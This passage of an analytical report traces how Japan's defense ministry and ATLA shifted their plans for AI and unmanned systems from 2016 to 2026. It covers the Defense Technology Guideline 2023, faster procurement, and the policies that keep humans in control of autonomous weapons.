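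There is still a good case for the original choice. The panel was dividing a research budget, and a small drone designed by the ministry in 2016 would have been obsolete long before 2022. Ukraine's success depends on civilian parts and small firms, and Japan also had an industry to turn to. When ATLA set up a rapid programme to buy interceptor drones, 38 companies sent proposals, according to a company release in sUAS News' *Terra Drone Selected for Japan’s ATLA Interceptor Drone Rapid Acquisition Program* (2026). Small drones that stay within sight would also have done little for the panel's main problem of watching a vast area of sea.

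The weakness was the panel's assumption that civilian advances would be available to Japan when it needed them. According to figures Ono takes from an Australian think tank, Japan ranked fifth in the world for research on drones, swarms and collaborative robots in 2003–2007 but had dropped out of the top five by 2019–2023. ATLA now requires interceptor drones to be made in Japan by companies with an established production base in the country, a condition the panel never discussed. The panel could have left the research to companies and still recommended regular small purchases, which would have given the forces practice and the companies a reason to build factories.

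The war has partly supported the panel's view of autonomy. Ono notes that each drone still needs its own operator, which is a serious limit for a country short of recruits. The one hard problem the panel identified in class 2 aircraft was advanced autonomy, including control of swarms, and Japan is still working on it. *MHI scores POC multi-drone contract* (Bell, 2026) reported in October 2026 that ATLA had hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to test a way to control many drones at once.

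## What later documents kept and changed, 2018 to 2023

The Strategy and the Outlook stayed in place until June 2023. By then the government had rewritten its defense policy twice, in December 2018 and December 2022, and both times it gave AI and unmanned systems more weight.

### 2018: AI as a possible game changer

On 18 December 2018 the cabinet adopted new National Defense Program Guidelines, halfway through the ten years that the 2013 edition was supposed to cover. The new guidelines were meant to cover the next decade or so, according to Kotani (2018) in *The Multi-Domain Defense Force*. Their main aim was a force that could combine operations in every domain, including space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *National Defense Program Guidelines (NDPG) and Medium Term Defense Program (MTDP)*.

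The government now wanted concentrated investment in "cutting-edge technologies including AI", according to the English version of the Japan Ministry of Defense's *R&D Vision* (2019). The Japanese wording, which ATLA (防衛装備庁) reproduced in a summary, gives AI as the only example of a potentially game-changing technology. Two years earlier, ATLA had listed AI, without a date, among technologies still in basic research.

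S&T Office Tokyo's *AI to augment Japan's defense in coming decade* describes an outline from the month before, in which the government planned to use AI to guide unmanned equipment, partly to cope with a shortage of recruits.

### 2019: a new research vision

The Ministry of Defense (防衛省) published its next research vision on 30 August 2019. It has five themes: the electromagnetic spectrum, continuous surveillance (including from space), cyber defense, underwater defense, and stand-off weapons, which strike from outside an enemy's reach. AI is not one of the themes, despite its promotion eight months earlier. As in 2016, the ministry spread AI across other fields.

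The ministry became more specific about the technology. ATLA (防衛装備庁) named no AI method in the Outlook, but the 2019 vision includes "AI & Deep Learning in Small Data" in its overview of future technologies. Small datasets are a practical problem for armed forces, which may have only a few images of a new foreign warship. ATLA also linked the vision to a research project on using AI to identify objects in radar images.

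Unmanned systems were most prominent under water. The ministry imagined submersibles, boats and aircraft coordinating among themselves in an area that a headquarters had chosen. Some would search for threats while others relayed messages, recharged submersibles or acted against the threats. ATLA's project list included a modular submersible that would assess its situation and decide what to do.

The ministry kept its 20-year horizon, with roadmaps running to 2038, but it wanted usable equipment much sooner. It would field an early version of a weapon and improve it in later "blocks". Engineers could also build a basic submersible and add modules for ocean surveys or longer voyages. On the roadmaps, the ministry marked which technologies ATLA would lead and where it would adopt the latest commercial work, a division the Strategy had described only in general terms.

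In a presentation that November, ATLA described the new approach as a move from "equipment" to "capability", with research aimed at what joint operations needed instead of better equipment for each service. The two most prominent changes in the 2023 Guideline, planning by capability and fielding early, were therefore under way four years earlier.

### 2022: unmanned systems become a priority of their own

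On 16 December 2022 the government adopted a National Security Strategy, a National Defense Strategy to replace the Guidelines, and a Defense Buildup Program worth about ¥43 trillion over five years. Unmanned defense capabilities are one of the National Defense Strategy's seven priorities and receive about ¥1 trillion of that money. The government's reasons were that unmanned systems are often cheaper than crewed ones, reduce casualties and can operate for long periods. It also thought combining them with AI and crewed equipment could transform how forces organise and fight.

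AI is not one of the seven priority capabilities. The Ministry of Defense (防衛省) later summarised the documents as calling for AI in unmanned systems, command and intelligence, and decision support. ATLA had listed all of these uses in 2016. The main difference was the schedule, since the government now wanted the priority capabilities in service by fiscal year 2027 or within about ten years.

### The 2023 Guideline replaces the Strategy and the Outlook

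The three documents also required the ministry to publish the technologies it considered important and its research prospects, so that companies could plan. It did so in the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Defense Technology Guideline 2023* (2023). According to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *「防衛技術指針 2023」の策定について* (2023), a notice of 28 June 2023, the Guideline replaces the Strategy, the Outlook and the 2019 vision. The ministry did not list the Unmanned Vision of 2016, so the roadmap for combat drones has no named successor.

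The notice also shows that ATLA never renewed the Outlook. A new edition was due in 2021 under the five-year rule, but the edition the ministry replaced in 2023 was still the one from August 2016. ATLA's *Medium- To Long-Term Technology Outlook*, a short web page, likewise goes straight from the 2016 edition to the 2023 Guideline. It describes the Outlook as "revised into" the Guideline, which overstates the continuity between them, because the Outlook consisted mainly of estimates of when researchers would solve particular technical problems, and the Guideline contains none.

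The ministry's central argument is that Japan may no longer be safe if it only keeps improving the equipment it has. It had built up tanks, ships and fighters mainly for intense fighting between regular armed forces. It now saw drones and civilian products influencing the war in Ukraine, and neighbouring countries combining new technology with deepfakes and other manipulation of information. The word "only" (のみ) matters because the ministry still planned to invest in conventional equipment, as it had in 2016, when improving existing equipment was one of ATLA's four directions.

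The ministry openly criticized its own research plans as so cautious that equipment took too long to reach the forces. It also said that its engineers, military users and policy staff did not always work together well enough, that new companies found it hard to take part in research, and that some established suppliers were leaving the defense business.

It organised its response under two "pillars". The first is to deliver equipment for the seven priorities within 5 or about 10 years. The second is to pursue technological superiority and capabilities that other countries lack, 10 years ahead and beyond. In 2016 the ministry had wanted superiority partly to protect Japan from technological surprise, and now it also wanted to create such surprises continually, as a deterrent.

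### Twelve capabilities

To choose technologies for the longer term, the ministry first asked where Japan would need an advantage. It settled on three domains: the physical domain, the information domain and the cognitive domain, which concerns how well commanders and their staff perceive, reason and decide. From these it derived 12 functions and capabilities:

1. unmanned and autonomous systems that limit the burden on personnel and harm to them and others
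2. new kinds of platform, such as deep-water vehicles and fixed installations
3. new uses of energy
4. new materials and manufacturing methods
5. faster and more accurate sensing
6. computing that processes vast amounts of information instantly
7. making visible what people could not see before
8. making virtual or fictitious information look real
9. predicting events in order to act first
10. networks that connect anyone, anywhere
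11. efficient cyber defense
12. stronger cognitive ability

The ministry gave examples of technologies for each capability and stressed that they were only examples. Its one firm requirement was that scientists already know the principle behind a technology, which rules out a time machine, for example.

Unmanned and autonomous systems come first, and the ministry considered them useful in all three domains. It wanted them to take over work from people, enter dangerous places, and operate where people cannot, such as under very high pressure. The 2016 documents had concentrated on what a machine could do alone, such as navigating or keeping formation. The 2023 examples mostly connect people with machines, through better interfaces, dialogue, control of remote "avatars" and brain–machine interfaces. This shift is sensible because a drone that plans its own route still has to interpret its commander's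 orders correctly.

AI is much less prominent. The Japanese original, the Japan Ministry of Defense's *防衛技術指針 2023* (2023), mentions it only twice in its list of technologies. In the category of making things visible, AI would help analyse large collections of data. In the prediction category, it would be part of advanced information processing. There the ministry hoped to build a "digital twin" of the Self-Defense Forces, a simulation of how they gather information, decide and act, and to forecast an opponent's moves.

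The ministry did not mention AI for several other capabilities that would need it. For cyber defense, it wanted to detect unknown attacks and break up attacks automatically, much as ATLA had in 2016. It no longer called for "counter-AI technology", which seems a strange omission for 2023. It discussed AI as a present danger mainly in connection with false information, which AI and social media were helping to spread.

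### Faster methods and civilian technology

The ministry divided its methods into creating, nurturing and understanding technology. To create technology, it wanted to rely less on "waterfall" development, in which engineers fix the requirements at the start and then complete one stage at a time. Engineers would instead build a version with only the minimum useful functions, try it with the troops, and improve it repeatedly. The ministry would borrow private companies' "agile" methods for software, and would give working prototypes to units before mass production.

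The ministry acknowledged that this could cause rework and delays, and that several versions in use at once could confuse troops. It proposed agreeing in advance with companies and users on how to handle these risks, and canceling projects that were unlikely to succeed.

The ministry planned to fund research from basic science through to practical use if the purpose was purely military, or if the work had civilian uses but no civilian investors. Otherwise it would follow the work of other ministries and companies from an early stage and adapt the results. It could not rely on industry alone for batteries, because civilian developers mostly want ones that last a long time, while the ministry also wanted ones that release a lot of energy at once. Its funding programme for basic research therefore included high-output batteries as a topic.

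The ministry also considered how its contracts kept start-ups away. They often ran for several years and paid only on delivery of the final product, which suits a large manufacturer better than a small firm. The ministry proposed shorter contracts for specific technologies and more flexible requirements. It would also match start-ups with established defense companies that could build their technology into complete systems.

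The ministry announced a research institute within ATLA to look for technologies with little previous connection to defense and take on riskier projects. It had not proposed such a body in 2016. ATLA opened the institute in October 2024 as the Defense Innovation Science and Technology Institute.

### 2016 and 2023 compared

| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13 functions from existing defense policy | Three domains where Japan needs an advantage |
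| Result | 57 technologies with estimates and 21 with future potential | 12 capabilities with examples of technologies |
| AI | Part of one of four directions, with its own undated entry | An example under two capabilities |
| Unmanned systems | One of four directions | First of 12 capabilities |
| Meaning of the dates | When researchers might clarify technical problems, up to 20 years ahead | When equipment should be in service, within 5 or about 10 years, with a second pillar beyond that |
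| Updates | Every five years in principle | When necessary |

The change from technologies to capabilities is smaller than it looks, because ATLA had also begun with functions in 2016 and worked back to the technology. The main difference is that the ministry stopped before the last step, a full catalogue with estimates. A list of capabilities is less likely to go out of date and leaves room for technologies the ministry does not yet know about, but it is harder to check. Readers can compare ATLA's 2016 estimate for aerial refuelling by drones with what has happened since, but no result would clearly show whether "faster and more accurate sensing" had been achieved.

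The lack of detail also conflicts with the aim of helping companies plan. A sensor maker would learn more from an estimate for one kind of sensor than from the Guideline's general heading. The ministry answered that Japan could lose its technological superiority by revealing too much, and that it would find out what companies needed by talking to them. Such talks may work for companies with regular access to officials, but they do less for the newcomers the ministry hoped to attract.

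The dates in the two documents also refer to different things, so "about 10 years" is much more ambitious in the Guideline than it was in the Outlook. The ministry set no date for AI itself in either document. The Guideline still presented AI as something to develop, and a plan for its everyday use came only in 2024.

Some of the continuity is certain. The ministry cited the Strategy in its 2019 vision as a basis for the earlier visions, and in 2023 it named the documents it was replacing. Technological superiority (技術的優越), the Strategy's first goal, returned as part of the second pillar. So did the idea of people with an eye for technology (目利き). In 2016 the ministry worried about finding such people, and in 2023 it gave that role to its own engineers, who would also "translate" between the forces and civilian researchers. It also kept the funding programme for basic research.

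Other similarities are weaker evidence of the 2016 documents' influence. In both 2016 and 2023, the ministry wanted unmanned systems partly because Japan had fewer young people, which any planner would have noticed. Trial use of prototypes resembles the rapid prototyping the ministry had admired in 2016, but by 2023 the ministry could also have learned the practice from Ukraine. The 12 capabilities do not follow the Outlook's 13 functions, and the ministry did not present them as a revision of that list.

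### How limits on military AI entered the texts

The first limit on the use of weapons in these documents appears in a footnote to the 2019 vision and applies only to underwater defense. The ministry specified there that all action against threats would take place "under appropriate human control" from a headquarters. In March 2019 Japan had told United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, so the footnote probably reflected a position the government already held.

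The ministry went further in the 2023 Guideline, writing that in activities that affect people's safety, "critical decisions should always be made by humans, not by machines". In the Japanese text, this sentence is an example of the safeguards that would be necessary, although the English reads like a firm rule. It follows a statement that the degree of human involvement should depend on the activity. The ministry did not define a critical decision or mention weapons in this passage.

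It did recognise that having a person in charge is not enough. Personnel would need the skills to supervise autonomous systems and understand the machines' intended actions, and the machines would have to interpret their supervisors' priorities correctly.

In July 2024 the ministry adopted its first basic policy on AI. According to The Japan News' *Japan’s Defence Ministry to use AI to search for targets* (2024), it chose seven areas for using AI: finding and identifying targets in radar and satellite images, intelligence, command, logistics, unmanned systems, cybersecurity and office work. The ministry described AI as a support for human judgement and considered human involvement essential. In an outline of the policy (防衛省), it also promised to address AI's limits and risks.

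The policy also sought to coordinate AI work, which had been scattered across separate fields since 2016. The ministry wanted projects to be consistent with one another and organisations to share data and specialists. With shared data, an AI system for recognising ships, for example, could learn from images held by several parts of the Self-Defense Forces.

In June 2025, ATLA issued a guideline on responsible AI in equipment research and development that turned the general principle into a procedure. It classifies projects as high or low risk by how much the AI affects a weapon's destructive power. High-risk projects undergo a legal and policy review as well as a technical one. ATLA will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, or any system that cannot comply with international law. Designers must also make clear where human responsibility lies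 and help operators understand and control the system.

The guideline is the strongest of the limits because it can stop a project, but it leaves difficult cases between remote control and full autonomy. One is ATLA's 2026 request for a drone that can act sensibly after losing contact with its supervisor. Few people would object to the drone returning to base on its own, but whether it could continue an attack would depend on how much a person had authorised beforehand. Because the guideline covers research and development, it may have little effect on finished weapons that Japan buys abroad.

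### The 2026 revision

Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae announced in October 2025 that the government would revise the three security documents by the end of 2026, earlier than planned. The draft purchase targets for unmanned systems would take Japan well beyond the 2016 research programme, but they do not determine how much control people would keep over the machines.
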